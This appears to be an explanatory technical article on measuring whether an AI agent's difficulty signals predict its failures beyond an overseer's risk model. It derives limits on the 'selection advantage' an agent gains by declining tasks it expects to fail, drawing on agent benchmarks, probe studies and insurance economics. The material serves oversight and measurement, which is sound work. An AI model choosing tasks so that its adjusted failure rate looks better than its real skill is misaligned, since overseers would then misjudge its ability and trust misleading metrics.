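# Measuring whether an AI model's difficulty signals outpredict an overseer's risk model

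## Risk adjustment, task selection and difficulty signals

Risk adjustment is a way to compare results when some workers had harder cases than others. A hospital that takes the sickest patients may see more deaths than its neighbour even if its doctors are better. Analysts therefore use each patient's records to estimate how many deaths to expect at a hospital, then compare the actual number with that estimate. The same method applies to AI agents, which take on whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program, and succeed or fail at them.

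Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent decline tasks and scores it on its failure rate, adjusted for the tasks' type and length (the time a skilled engineer would need). The company offers the agent 400 bug fixes, half short and half long. Based on past records, the company expects failure on 20% of short fixes and 70% of long ones. The agent accepts 100 of each and fails on 70 of the 200, a rate of 35%. The expected number of failures for that mix is 20 + 70 = 90, a rate of 45%, so after adjustment the agent looks ten percentage points better than expected.

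A more capable agent would produce this result, but so would an ordinary agent that declined the tasks it was most likely to fail among both the short fixes and the long ones. The company adjusts only for type and length, so it cannot tell which agent it has. If it attributes the 35% failure rate to skill and gives an ordinary agent work that the agent is not allowed to decline, the agent will go back to failing 45% of the time.

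The company is the overseer here, and its adjustment features, written X, are task type and length. Its risk model is the formula that predicts the chance of failure from X. If the ten points come from the agent's choice of tasks, they are the agent's selection advantage. The agent's private information is what it knows about its chance of failure beyond what X shows.

### How selection survives adjustment

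Health insurance has the longest record of this problem. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays private insurers a fixed sum for each person they enrol, and since 2004 it has scaled that sum by a risk score based partly on the person's diagnoses. Brown, Duggan and colleagues, in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, illustrate the effect of this adjustment with three groups of equal size. Healthy people cost 5 each, cancer patients in remission cost 6, and cancer patients in chemotherapy cost 13. Without adjustment, an insurer receives the average, 8, for everybody and gains most from healthy people. If the payment depends on a cancer diagnosis, the insurer receives 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for a cancer patient. It then gains nothing from healthy people but 3.5 from each patient in remission, before the cost of attracting them.

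So the insurer stops looking for people who are cheap and starts looking for people who are "cheap for their risk score". Survey data were consistent with this. After 2004, the people joining private plans had higher risk scores than before, relative to those who stayed in traditional Medicare, and lower costs given their scores. Insurers had room to select this way because the new formula explained 11% of the variation in the next year's spending, while earlier surveys of the research estimated that insurers could predict 20 to 25% or more. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that favourable selection will add $57 billion to payments in 2026, about 11% of what traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people.

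An overseer who adjusts for task length changes a coding agent's incentives in the same way. The agent can no longer raise its score by sticking to short fixes, but it can by finding the easy ones among the long fixes.

None of this requires an intention to mislead. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Google engineers built for their own bug-repair agent to spare colleagues from reviewing patches that were unlikely to work. A language model reads the bug report before the agent starts and estimates the chance of a successful repair, and the agent skips bugs that score below a threshold. On 174 bugs that people had reported, with 20 attempts at each, 11% of attempts succeeded. On the bugs that the filter kept, 21% of the same agent's attempts succeeded. Google did not adjust these figures for difficulty. Some of the ten-point rise probably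 came from features that an overseer could record, and that part is not selection advantage in the sense used here.

### What task length leaves unexplained

Length is the best-studied adjustment feature for software tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has timed human engineers on a set of tasks and had AI systems attempt the same ones. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their starting point was a formula that could serve as a risk model:

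log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is the ability of the AI system, and β is the drop in the log-odds of success each time t doubles. An overseer would set α to a reference agent's ability and use 1 − p as the predicted chance of failure.

The time a task takes a human predicts AI success well over the whole range of task lengths. But Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length between about 2 and 30 minutes, so an overseer whose tasks fall in that range gains little by adjusting for length. METR's researchers had already noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that other factors also substantially affect difficulty.

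Repeated runs indicate roughly how much variation in success task length leaves unexplained. If length fixed the chance of success and everything else were luck, an AI system's runs at a given task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%. Tasks of equal length therefore differ a good deal, and an AI system solves some of them almost every time and others almost never. Some of this variation is specific to the AI system. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for all systems together, and still had to allow for an extra correlation between runs of the same system on the same task. An agent that could tell these tasks apart beforehand would have many to choose from at the same length.

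### Three kinds of difficulty signal

A difficulty signal, written S, is anything taken from the AI model that may predict its failure.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) record the activations at the last token (word fragment) of a question, before the model has produced any of its answer. They then let the model answer and mark the result. The difference between the average activations for questions it got right and questions it got wrong defines a direction, and a new question's position along that direction is its score. This score is available before the model attempts the question and takes no more computation than processing the question once. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, which an overseer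 who rents a model from its developer will usually lack.

Self-reported confidence is the chance of success a model gives when asked, either as a stated number or through the probability it puts on a word such as "yes". An overseer can ask before, during or after an attempt. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked at all three stages, using a second agent built on the same model as the one doing the work. Before the attempt, the second agent saw the task description and could read the code but not run it. During the attempt, it saw the work completed at the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch.

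The sampled pass rate is the share of repeated attempts at the same task that succeed. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used 50 attempts per question for small models and 5 for a larger one, because its attempts took more compute. The rate can be calculated only after someone has marked the attempts. An agent could use it to choose tasks only if it were allowed to make trial attempts first, for example by running the project's tests on several drafts before accepting the job.

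An agent that must accept or decline a task at the outset can base that choice only on the signals available then. Overseers are often more lenient. If an agent can drop a task halfway without penalty, or withhold finished work that looks wrong, it can also use later signals to select, and a failure rate computed only on submitted work will reflect that selection.

### Scoring a predictor

AUROC, one of two measures that recur in studies of these signals, measures how well a predictor ranks failures as riskier than successes. It is the fraction of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the predictor gave the failure the higher risk, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

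Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give a small example in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. An agent attempted two tasks from Django, a web software project, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor assigns a failure risk of 0.1 to every run of the easier task and 0.9 to every run of the harder one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong, so its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs carry the same risk. It would not help someone decide whether to abort a run in progress. An agent deciding which task to accept needs to compare tasks, so for that decision 0.90 is the relevant figure.

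The Brier score measures the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared difference between the predicted chance of failure and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Lower is better. In the Django case, 18 runs had the likelier outcome, with a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01 each, and two did not, with a squared error of 0.9² = 0.81 each. The average is 0.09. A predictor that gave 0.5 to every run would score 0.25.

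The measures can lead to different conclusions. If the two predicted risks are changed to 0.01 and 0.02, the AUROC is still 0.90 because the order has not changed, but the Brier score rises to 0.48, far worse than predicting 0.5 every time. Stated confidence often understates risk in this way. Kaddour and colleagues found that one coding model put the chance of success at 73% on average for finished patches, but only 35% of them were correct. An agent or overseer with past results can correct the scale of such a signal, but rescaling cannot improve how well it ranks tasks by risk.

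### Predicting failure and adding to a prediction

Psychologists use the term incremental validity for how much a new measure improves prediction beyond the measures already in use. Hunsley and Meyer, in *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment*, point out that the order of entry matters, because the measure entered first is credited with any predictive power the two share. An overseer enters the adjustment features first, since the adjustment has already removed whatever they predict.

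A study of a difficulty signal may be answering any of three questions:

- Does the signal predict failure at all?
- Does it predict failure better than the risk model does?
- Do the risk model and the signal together predict failure better than the risk model alone?

For task selection, the only relevant question is how well the difficulty signals and the risk model predict together. The same distinction applies in medical statistics. According to *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, the value of a new disease marker *X\** depends on comparing *r(X)*, the prediction from established markers, with *r(X, X\*)*, the prediction from established and new markers together, rather than with *r(X\*)*, the prediction from the new marker alone.

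The 400 bug fixes show how far apart the answers can be. Suppose the agent carries a signal that is either "warning" or "no warning", and that 100 fixes fall into each combination of length and signal, with these failure rates:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Short fix | 10% | 30% |
| Long fix | 60% | 80% |

The risk model sees only length, and predicts 20% and 70%. The signal alone gives 35% and 55%. Their scores over all 400 fixes are:

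| Predictor | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall failure rate only | 0.50 | 0.248 |
| Signal alone | 0.60 | 0.238 |
| Risk model alone | 0.75 | 0.185 |
| Risk model and signal | 0.80 | 0.175 |

On its own, the signal predicts failure hardly better than the overall failure rate does, and much worse than the risk model. Yet an agent that accepts only the 200 fixes without a warning fails on 10 + 60 = 70 of them, the same result that looked like skill in the opening case. The full prediction differs from the risk model's by 0.1 in every combination, so the prediction gap (the average squared difference) is 0.01, and the Brier score falls by the same amount. A small gap can therefore accompany a noticeable advantage from task selection, and a formula relates the size of the gap to the largest advantage that selection can give. AUROC is a poor guide here because, according to *Circulating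 Biomarkers for Cardiovascular Disease Risk Prediction in Patients With Cardiovascular Disease*, it responds weakly to small improvements when the baseline model already ranks well.

Conversely, a probe that only detected long fixes would reach a respectable AUROC of 0.75 but add nothing to the risk model, which already accounts for fix length. If an agent used this probe to decide which tasks to decline, a larger share of its remaining tasks would be short fixes, and the risk model would predict correspondingly fewer failures.

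In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test the hypothesis that a signal adds nothing. In the notation used here, the hypothesis is Y ⟂ S | X, meaning that the outcome Y is independent of the signal S among cases with the same X. They also construct a general version of the weak but informative predictor. The outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity, an unrecorded one and noise. An algorithm estimates the recorded part exactly. A human expert sees both parts but registers only whether each is positive or negative, with further noise. For some distributions, the algorithm is more accurate than the expert even after the best linear correction of the expert's forecasts. Those forecasts still contain information about the unrecorded part that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data.

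### A gap relative to which predictor?

Suppose the warning in the example only tracks whether the bug report lacks steps for reproducing the fault. Nobody recorded that, so the agent gets its ten points, and the prediction gap relative to the features now in use is 0.01. But the overseer could start recording it, so the gap relative to the best predictor an outsider could build is zero. The first gap determines how far today's adjusted failure rates can mislead, and the second determines whether better records would fix this. Only a nonzero second gap would mean that the AI model has information about its own failures that nobody else can get.

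The risk model's formula matters as well as its features. A model that fits a straight line to METR's data misses the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so a signal that only restated a task's length could appear to add information. Alur and colleagues note that X in their test can be either the features or one algorithm's prediction. If X is the features, a positive result means that the signal could improve any algorithm trained on them, but if X is the prediction, the result may mean only that the algorithm used its features badly.

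An outsider can improve on length and type in several ways. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compare their probes with classifiers given only a numerical summary of the question's text. An overseer can also ask a peer model, a different AI model, to predict the failures from the same questions. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about the task improves predictions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in Python projects. They predicted which agents would solve tasks held out from training. Using only each agent's average success rate gave an AUROC of 0.718. Adding a language model's ratings of the problem statement raised it to 0.786. The best combination, which also used the code, the tests and the reference solution, reached 0.841.

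A signal that beats the 0.718 baseline might contain only what any reader of the problem statement could see. The 0.841 predictor is much harder to beat, perhaps unfairly so for live work, where no reference solution exists until somebody has done the task. Ge and colleagues also report an upper limit of 0.945, from a model fitted to all the outcomes, including the held-out ones. No outsider could have that model before the attempts. Somebody will eventually build an outside predictor that beats 0.841, so any gap that remains against today's strongest one may still shrink.

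## How a gap in prediction limits selection

An overseer who knows how much a difficulty signal improves on the risk model can work out how much an agent could gain by choosing tasks with that signal. The calculation needs only averages and squares. Let Y be the outcome of a task, 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and let

- r be the chance of failure that the risk model predicts from X,
- q be the actual chance of failure among tasks with the same X and S,
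- D = q − r be the difference between them.

A task with a negative D is easier than the risk model implies. In the example of the 400 bug fixes, D is −0.1 for every fix without a warning and +0.1 for every fix with one.

### From Brier scores to the gap

The risk model's error on a task is r − Y, which equals (q − Y) − D. Squaring both sides gives

(r − Y)² = (q − Y)² − 2D(q − Y) + D²

Now take the average over all tasks. Among tasks with the same X and S, D is constant and the outcomes average q, so the middle term averages zero. That leaves

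mean of (r − Y)² − mean of (q − Y)² = mean of D²

The left side is the fall in the Brier score when q replaces r, and the right side is the prediction gap. Nobody can observe q for a single task, but an overseer can estimate both Brier scores from outcomes.

Suppose half of the tasks in a group fail 10% of the time and half fail 30% of the time. The risk model predicts a 20% chance of failure for every task, but the signal distinguishes the two halves. The risk model's Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. With the signal, the score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 on the easier half and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the harder half, an average of 0.15. The score falls by 0.01, which equals D² for every task in the group.

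### From the gap to the largest advantage

Suppose the risk model is right on average, so D averages zero over all offered tasks. An agent accepts a share a of them, using only X and S, and gets a selection advantage of g. The accepted tasks then have an average D of −g, because they fail that much less often than predicted. For the overall average to be zero, the declined tasks' average D must be ga/(1 − a).

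Within any group, the average of the squares is at least the square of the average. So

mean of D² ≥ a × g² + (1 − a) × (ga/(1 − a))² = g² × a/(1 − a)

Since D averages zero, the mean of D² is the square of its standard deviation, sd(D). Rearranging gives the limit:

g ≤ sd(D) × √((1 − a)/a)

In the example, sd(D) is 0.10. If the agent accepts half of the tasks, the square root is 1 and the limit is 10 percentage points. The agent reaches this limit by accepting the tasks that fail 10% of the time.

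Because the limit depends on the square root of the gap, even a small gap can allow a sizeable advantage. When an agent accepts half of its tasks, a gap of 0.0025 allows an advantage of up to 5 points. To rule out an advantage of more than 2 points, an overseer would need a gap of 0.0004 or less. The limit also falls as the agent accepts more tasks, from three times sd(D) when it accepts a tenth of them to a third of sd(D) when it accepts nine tenths. An overseer who cannot shrink the gap can therefore still limit selection by restricting how often an agent may decline.

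A risk model can also be wrong on average. If it predicts 25% for tasks that fail 20% of the time, every agent looks five points better than it is, even one that accepts every task. Those five points do not come from the agent's choice of tasks. Once the overseer subtracts them, the same limit applies to the rest, with sd(D) measured around D's average. The square root of the gap includes the average error, so it is larger than sd(D), and an overseer who uses it instead gets a limit that is too high.

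### The exact maximum

The limit uses only the spread of D, but an overseer who knows the whole distribution can calculate the exact maximum advantage. The agent does best by accepting the tasks with the lowest D until it has its share, picking at random among ties at the cutoff. Any other selection leaves out a task with a lower D than one it includes, and swapping the two would raise the advantage.

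In the example, an agent that accepts a fifth of the tasks has a limit of 20 points, which would require no failures. But even the easiest tasks fail 10% of the time, so the true maximum is still 10 points.

A different group of tasks would allow the full 20 percentage points. Suppose a fifth of the tasks never fail and the rest fail 25% of the time. As before, the average failure rate is 20%, the Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.15, and sd(D) is 0.10. The figures below are in percentage points.

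| Share accepted | Limit from sd(D) | Maximum if half fail at 10% and half at 30% | Maximum if a fifth never fail and the rest fail at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 20 |

The Brier scores are the same for both groups, so the gap alone cannot tell an overseer which maximum applies.

An agent that tries to fail as rarely as possible would rank tasks by q, whereas ranking them by D gives the largest selection advantage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the best rule for a classifier that may decline inputs but must keep its error rate below a target. The classifier accepts every input whose risk (here q) is below a threshold, declines those above it and randomises at the threshold.

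Selecting by q instead of D can greatly reduce the selection advantage. If the coding agent accepts the 200 bug fixes with the lowest q, it takes all the short ones and fails on 20% of them, as the risk model predicts, so its selection advantage is zero. If it accepts the 200 with the lowest D, it takes the fixes without a warning and gains the full ten points. Google's bug-repair filter ranks bugs by their estimated chance of success, so its advantage could be well below the maximum.

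### What refitting would remove

Part of the gap may be the fault of the risk model's formula. Let c be the actual chance of failure given X alone, which is the best prediction that any formula could make from the adjustment features. Then D = (q − c) + (c − r). Among tasks with the same X, q averages c, so the cross term disappears when we square and average:

mean of D² = mean of (c − r)² + mean of (q − c)²

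Refitting the risk model on enough data would remove the (c − r)² part, but to reduce the (q − c)² part, an overseer has to record information that X doesn't contain.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) proves a general version of this split for every proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a forecaster gets the best average score by giving the true probabilities. *Beyond calibration* (2022) applies the idea to a classifier's own scores. It calls the error in the scores "calibration loss" and the differences in risk among cases with the same score "grouping loss".

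A well-calibrated forecast can still leave a large gap. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, the forecast is 50% for every case, but half of the cases have a 90% chance of the outcome and half have a 10% chance. The forecast is perfectly calibrated because the outcome occurs in half of the cases. Yet the gap is 0.16, and an agent that could tell the halves apart and accepted the better one would gain 40 percentage points. Recalibration only replaces each predicted value with another, so it would not reduce the gap. Refitting with a recorded feature that separates the halves would close it, but the whole gap remains if only the agent's signal separates them.

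Most real gaps will combine recorded information that the formula ignores with private information that only the agent has. Suppose the tasks rated at 20% are half single-file fixes, which fail 14% of the time, and half multi-file fixes, which fail 26% of the time. The company records the number of files, but its formula ignores it. The agent's signal divides each kind into two equal groups, with failure rates 8 percentage points below and above that kind's average. The total gap is 0.01. Refitting the formula to include the number of files would remove 0.06² = 0.0036 and leave 0.08² = 0.0064. An agent that accepts only a quarter of the tasks can gain 14 points before the refit by taking the single-file fixes in the lower-risk group. After the refit it can gain only 8, because the other 6 points came from the number of files, which the company already records.

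### Converting other measures

Researchers often report log-loss instead of the Brier score. Log-loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on the gap:

mean of D² ≤ ½ × (fall in log-loss from r to q)

If r is already the best prediction from X, the fall in log-loss is the conditional mutual information between the outcome and the signal, which is how much information the signal adds about the outcome once X is known. The prediction gap is at most half of this quantity, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) uses the same inequality to show how little a probe can add when the extra evidence is weak. Some studies report information in bits, including *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which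 measures the part that a chosen type of probe can extract. Multiplying bits by 0.69 converts them to nats.

In the 10% and 30% example, log-loss falls from 0.500 to 0.468. Half of that fall is 0.016, which overestimates the true gap of 0.010 and raises the limit for an agent that accepts half of its tasks from 10 points to about 13. The overestimate is much larger when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 2%, half of the fall in log-loss is roughly 13 times the true gap. An overseer who has both measures should therefore use the Brier score.

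No such conversion exists for AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. The failure rate also affects how far apart the probabilities must be to produce a given AUROC. The four cases below show how misleading a rise in AUROC can be. The last column assumes the agent accepts half of the tasks.

| Case | AUROC with r | AUROC with q | Gap | Largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
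| Risk model predicts 30% for short fixes and 60% for long ones; the actual rates are 20% and 70% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.010 | 10 points |
| Risk model is right for each length; the signal adds a warning | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 10 points |
| Tasks rated at 20% are half at 10% and half at 30% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.010 | 10 points |
| Tasks rated at 2% are half at 0.78% and half at 3.22% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.00015 | 1.2 points |

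In the top row, an agent gains ten points by accepting short fixes, and AUROC does not change. The bottom two rows have the same rise in AUROC, but one allows about eight times as much selection as the other.

AUROC responds weakly to additions to a good model, so it can also hide a useful signal. In an example from *Alternative Performance Measures for Prediction Models*, a new marker raises AUROC by only 0.019, from 0.822 to 0.841, and raises the scaled Brier score from 0.306 to 0.344. The scaled Brier score is the share of an uninformed forecast's squared error that a model removes. If half of the patients had the disease, the ordinary Brier score would fall by 0.0095. The same fall in an overseer's data would allow an advantage of up to 9.7 points for an agent that accepted half of its tasks.

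Some of this shrinkage has causes other than the choice of measure. Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers*, simulated adding a risk factor to an existing model and found that accuracy improved less when the model was already accurate. A signal that doubles the odds of failure raises a 50% chance to 67%, but a 5% chance only to 9.5%. A better risk model whose predictions are closer to 0 and 1 can therefore leave less room for selection through the same signal.

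### Which way the limit runs

The limit applies only to choices based on X and the measured signal. An agent that knows more can ignore the extra information, so its best possible advantage is at least the exact maximum through the measured signal, and it may be much larger. A gap near zero therefore shows that the measured signal is of little use for selection, but the agent may still have private information that the signal does not carry. Hendren (2013), in *Private Information and Insurance Rejections*, proves a similar result for people's stated forecasts of their own risk.

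The size of the measured gap can depend heavily on which signal the overseer collects. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had four language models answer multiple-choice questions and compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it put on its chosen answer. The answer probabilities predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. An overseer who collected only stated confidence would probably have found a much smaller gap than one who collected the answer probabilities.

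An overseer can also set a ceiling without measuring any signal. If an agent knew every outcome in advance, q would always be 0 or 1, and the gap would equal the risk model's Brier score. This ceiling is usually too high to be useful because it includes chance variation that no agent could foresee. Two independent attempts at each task are enough to estimate a lower ceiling for an agent that knows each task's chance of failure but not the outcome of each attempt.

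Errors in estimating q lower the measured gap. The Brier score on new tasks falls by the true gap minus the average squared difference between the analyst's fitted forecast and q. Suppose the analyst in the example estimates 5% and 35% instead of 10% and 30%. The Brier score then falls by only 0.0075, which suggests a limit of 8.7 points for an agent that accepts half of the tasks, although the agent can still gain 10 points. The calculated limit is therefore safe only if the analyst has combined X and S well.

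The opposite error is also possible, because a probe may read information that the model never uses when it chooses. Kumaran tested for this in Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, which answered a question and later decided whether to submit the answer or abstain. Kumaran trained two probes on the model's activations from just after it answered, before it was told it could abstain. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached an AUROC of 0.66, while a probe for the later decision reached 0.94. The two probes read almost perpendicular directions in the activations (cosine −0.01). Most of what determined the model's choice was therefore separate from what the correctness probe could read.

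In every combination of model and question set, however, models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. The difference was only 3 to 22 percentage points in the four models that answered without written reasoning. An earlier experiment showed that internal confidence influences such choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) added a "confidence" direction to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, or subtracted it. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence extreme and on 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. After they accounted for stated confidence and answer probabilities, any other information about correctness that a probe could read did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

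GPT-4o's results in the same study show how far actual selection can fall short of what is possible. The model got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer them all. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 30.9% of the rest wrong. If the declined questions had included every one it would have answered wrongly, it would have made no errors.

The formula also gives the minimum gap needed for a given advantage. If the risk model predicts 36.3% for every question, an advantage of 5.4 points over it at that acceptance rate requires a gap of at least 0.0022. This figure is approximate because it assumes that the option to abstain changed only which questions GPT-4o answered, but GPT-4o's preferred answer stayed the same on only 82% of questions.

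Information a model does not use may still affect its results if someone else uses it. A developer could use a probe as a filter, as Google did with its bug-report ratings, and decline tasks on the agent's behalf. The limit calculated from the probe would then apply to the agent and filter together, even if the agent alone would have chosen no better than chance.

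## Insurance applicants' forecasts of their own risk

Economists have run this kind of test on people for more than twenty years, mostly in long-term care insurance, which pays for nursing homes and care at home. The insurer, like the overseer, predicts risk from what it can observe. It records an applicant's age and health, predicts the chance of a claim and sets a price. The applicant's own forecast is the signal. The incentives are opposite, because an applicant gains by being riskier than the insurer thinks, while an agent looks better when its tasks are easier than the overseer thinks. In both settings, the analyst tests whether the forecast predicts outcomes among cases that look alike to the insurer or overseer.

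### Forecasts of nursing home entry

*Private Information and its Effect on Market Equilibrium* (Finkelstein and McGarry, 2003) uses a survey of Americans whose average age was 79. In 1995 interviewers asked them to estimate the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would move to a nursing home within five years, and later interviews recorded who did. The 5,072 people who answered gave an average of 18%, and 16% of them entered a home. Individual answers were much cruder than that average suggests, with almost half of the respondents saying zero and 14% saying fifty. About 8% of those who said zero had bought long-term care insurance, so some of them probably meant "unlikely".

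The test is a regression:

entry = Xβ₁ + β₂B + ε

Here entry is 1 for people who entered a home and 0 for the rest, B is the forecast on a scale from 0 to 1, X is the insurer's information, and ε is the unexplained part. The coefficient β₂ measures how much the chance of entry rises with the forecast among people with the same X. If the forecast added nothing to the insurer's information, β₂ would be zero.

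The answer depends on what goes into X. Finkelstein and McGarry did not know exactly how insurers set prices from application forms, so they tried four versions of X. The first had no controls, and the second had only age. The third had nearly everything on the application forms of five leading insurers, including dozens of health conditions, plus income and wealth, which most insurers did not ask about. This version was more detailed than the insurers' own pricing, which used age and two or three broad health classes. The fourth used only the prediction of an actuarial model that much of the industry used, which is based on a person's age, sex and which of seven health states they are in.

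| Insurer's information held constant | Coefficient on the forecast (standard error) | Variation explained, with the forecast included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 (0.024) | 0.4% |
| Age | 0.073 (0.023) | 10.4% |
| Application forms, income and wealth | 0.041 (0.022) | 16.9% |
| Actuarial prediction | 0.044 (0.022) | 10.0% |

Without controls, a forecast ten percentage points higher was associated with a chance of entry about one point higher. Controlling for the actuarial prediction reduced that difference to 0.4 points, so more than half of the forecast's apparent predictive power came from information the insurer could see. The remaining association is significant at the 5% level when controlling for the actuarial prediction, but only at the 10% level with the full set of controls.

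The forecast also adds little information. The actuarial prediction explained 9.9% of the variation in entry by itself and 10.0% with the forecast added. This lowers the average squared error by about 0.0001, which would allow someone who could choose half of the cases a selection advantage of roughly one percentage point.

The actuarial model exaggerated differences between people. When its prediction rose by ten points, actual entry rose by only about five. The regression rescales the prediction before measuring what the applicant's forecast adds, so the forecast cannot appear informative just by correcting that exaggeration. An overseer who compared a signal with an unadjusted risk model could mistake such a correction for new information.

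Several checks suggest that people knew more than the coefficients show. Many respondents had answered the same question in 1993, and when Finkelstein and McGarry included both answers in their model, each predicted nursing home entry. If the 1995 answer had captured everything people knew, the older one should have added nothing. They also added facts that insurers could have collected but did not, such as education, a spouse's health, and the number of children and how near they lived. These facts improved the prediction but left the coefficient on the forecast unchanged. An insurer that collected them would have predicted entry better than its competitors without learning what its applicants knew.

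The result looked similar among the 90% of people without insurance. Those with insurance might have given higher forecasts because their insurance would pay for the nursing home, but that cannot explain much of the result.

### Private information without riskier customers

The standard test for private information in insurance checks whether people who buy more cover make more claims than others whom the insurer rates alike, without using applicants' own forecasts. By this test, long-term care insurance appeared free of private information. In the survey, 14.6% of people with insurance entered a nursing home, compared with 19.1% of people without it. Among people with the same actuarial prediction, the insured were 1.2 percentage points less likely to enter, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finkelstein and McGarry also examined 144,798 policies from one large insurer and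 found little sign that customers with more generous cover used nursing homes more.

Yet private information was influencing who bought insurance. Among people with the same actuarial prediction, those whose own forecast was ten points higher were about one point more likely to have insurance. By itself, this would make the insured riskier than their actuarial predictions implied. Finkelstein and McGarry estimated how much riskier they would be if beliefs about risk were the only systematic influence on buying. They divided the forecast's effect on nursing home entry by its effect on coverage, 0.044 / 0.103, and got 43 percentage points. Other versions with the same control gave 23 to 59 points. These are large extrapolations, since forecasts explained very little of who bought insurance, but every version implied that the insured would be riskier.

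Another factor must therefore have had the opposite effect. Suppose an insurer expects 20% of a group of similar applicants to enter a nursing home. Half of the buyers know that their own chance is 26%. The other half buy because they are cautious, but they also look after themselves, so their chance is 14%. Buyers then enter at the 20% rate the insurer expected, even though half of them bought because of what they privately knew. The published version of the study, *Multiple Dimensions of Private Information* (2006), describes these two kinds of buyer as people who know they are high-risk and people with a strong taste for insurance who turn out to be lower-risk than insurers expect.

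Finkelstein and McGarry measured caution by the share of preventive care, such as flu shots and cancer screening, that each person had received. With the actuarial prediction held constant, people who had received all of it were 5.5 percentage points less likely to enter a nursing home than people who had received none, and 5.1 percentage points more likely to have insurance. Flu shots are unlikely to be the main cause of the lower admission rate, though they may prevent a few admissions. People who received more preventive care also had fewer hip fractures, which flu shots don't prevent, and were wealthier.

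The evidence about caution weakened when Finkelstein and McGarry held all the application-form items constant. The two differences shrank to 1.9 and 1.3 points, and neither was statistically significant. Controlling for wealth alone did not have this effect. Some of what looked like caution may have been better health that an insurer could see.

Even so, an ordinary adjusted failure rate does not prove that an agent has no private information. An agent might decline some tasks because it expects to fail them, and decline others for an unrelated reason that happens to remove easy ones. The effects on its failure rate could cancel out. If the agent then stopped declining tasks for the unrelated reason, perhaps because its instructions changed, a selection advantage would appear even though the agent had learned nothing new about its tasks. Asking for forecasts can reveal the private information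 before this happens, though whether AI agents act on their forecasts is a separate question.

### A lower bound from noisy answers

People may round their answers, misunderstand percentages or not bother to think. Hendren worked out what an analyst can still conclude. Let P be a person's actual belief about the chance of a loss, Z the answer they give, and L the loss itself. The first assumption is that people cannot report more than they know:

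Pr(L | X, P, Z) = Pr(L | X, P)

A person's answer gives no information about the loss beyond what their belief and recorded features, X, already give. So if answers predict losses among people with the same X, beliefs must predict them too. A positive result therefore shows that people have private information, no matter how badly they express it.

The answers do not have to be probabilities. If every respondent reversed the scale, the analyst would find that low answers went with high risk and would make the same predictions. A similar test can therefore use a probe score or any other number from an AI model. However, the first assumption suits stated confidence better than a probe score, because a probe can read information in the activations that the model never uses.

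Measuring the amount of private information requires a second, stronger assumption that beliefs are right on average, so that among people who believe their chance of a loss is 30%, 30% suffer it. The analyst's prediction from X and Z is then the average belief of people with the same X and Z. These averages vary less than individual beliefs, so the analyst sees only part of the true spread in risk.

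Hendren measures that spread with

m(p) = E[P | P ≥ p] − p

This is the average risk of everyone at least as risky as a given person, minus that person's own risk. It matters to insurers because an offer that attracts someone with a 10% risk will also attract everyone with a higher risk who looks the same to the insurer.

Suppose half of the applicants in a group have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk, and the insurer cannot tell them apart. For an applicant at 10%, everyone in the group is at least as risky, and the group's average risk is 20%, so m is 10 percentage points. For an applicant at 30%, m is zero. The average m across the group is 5 percentage points.

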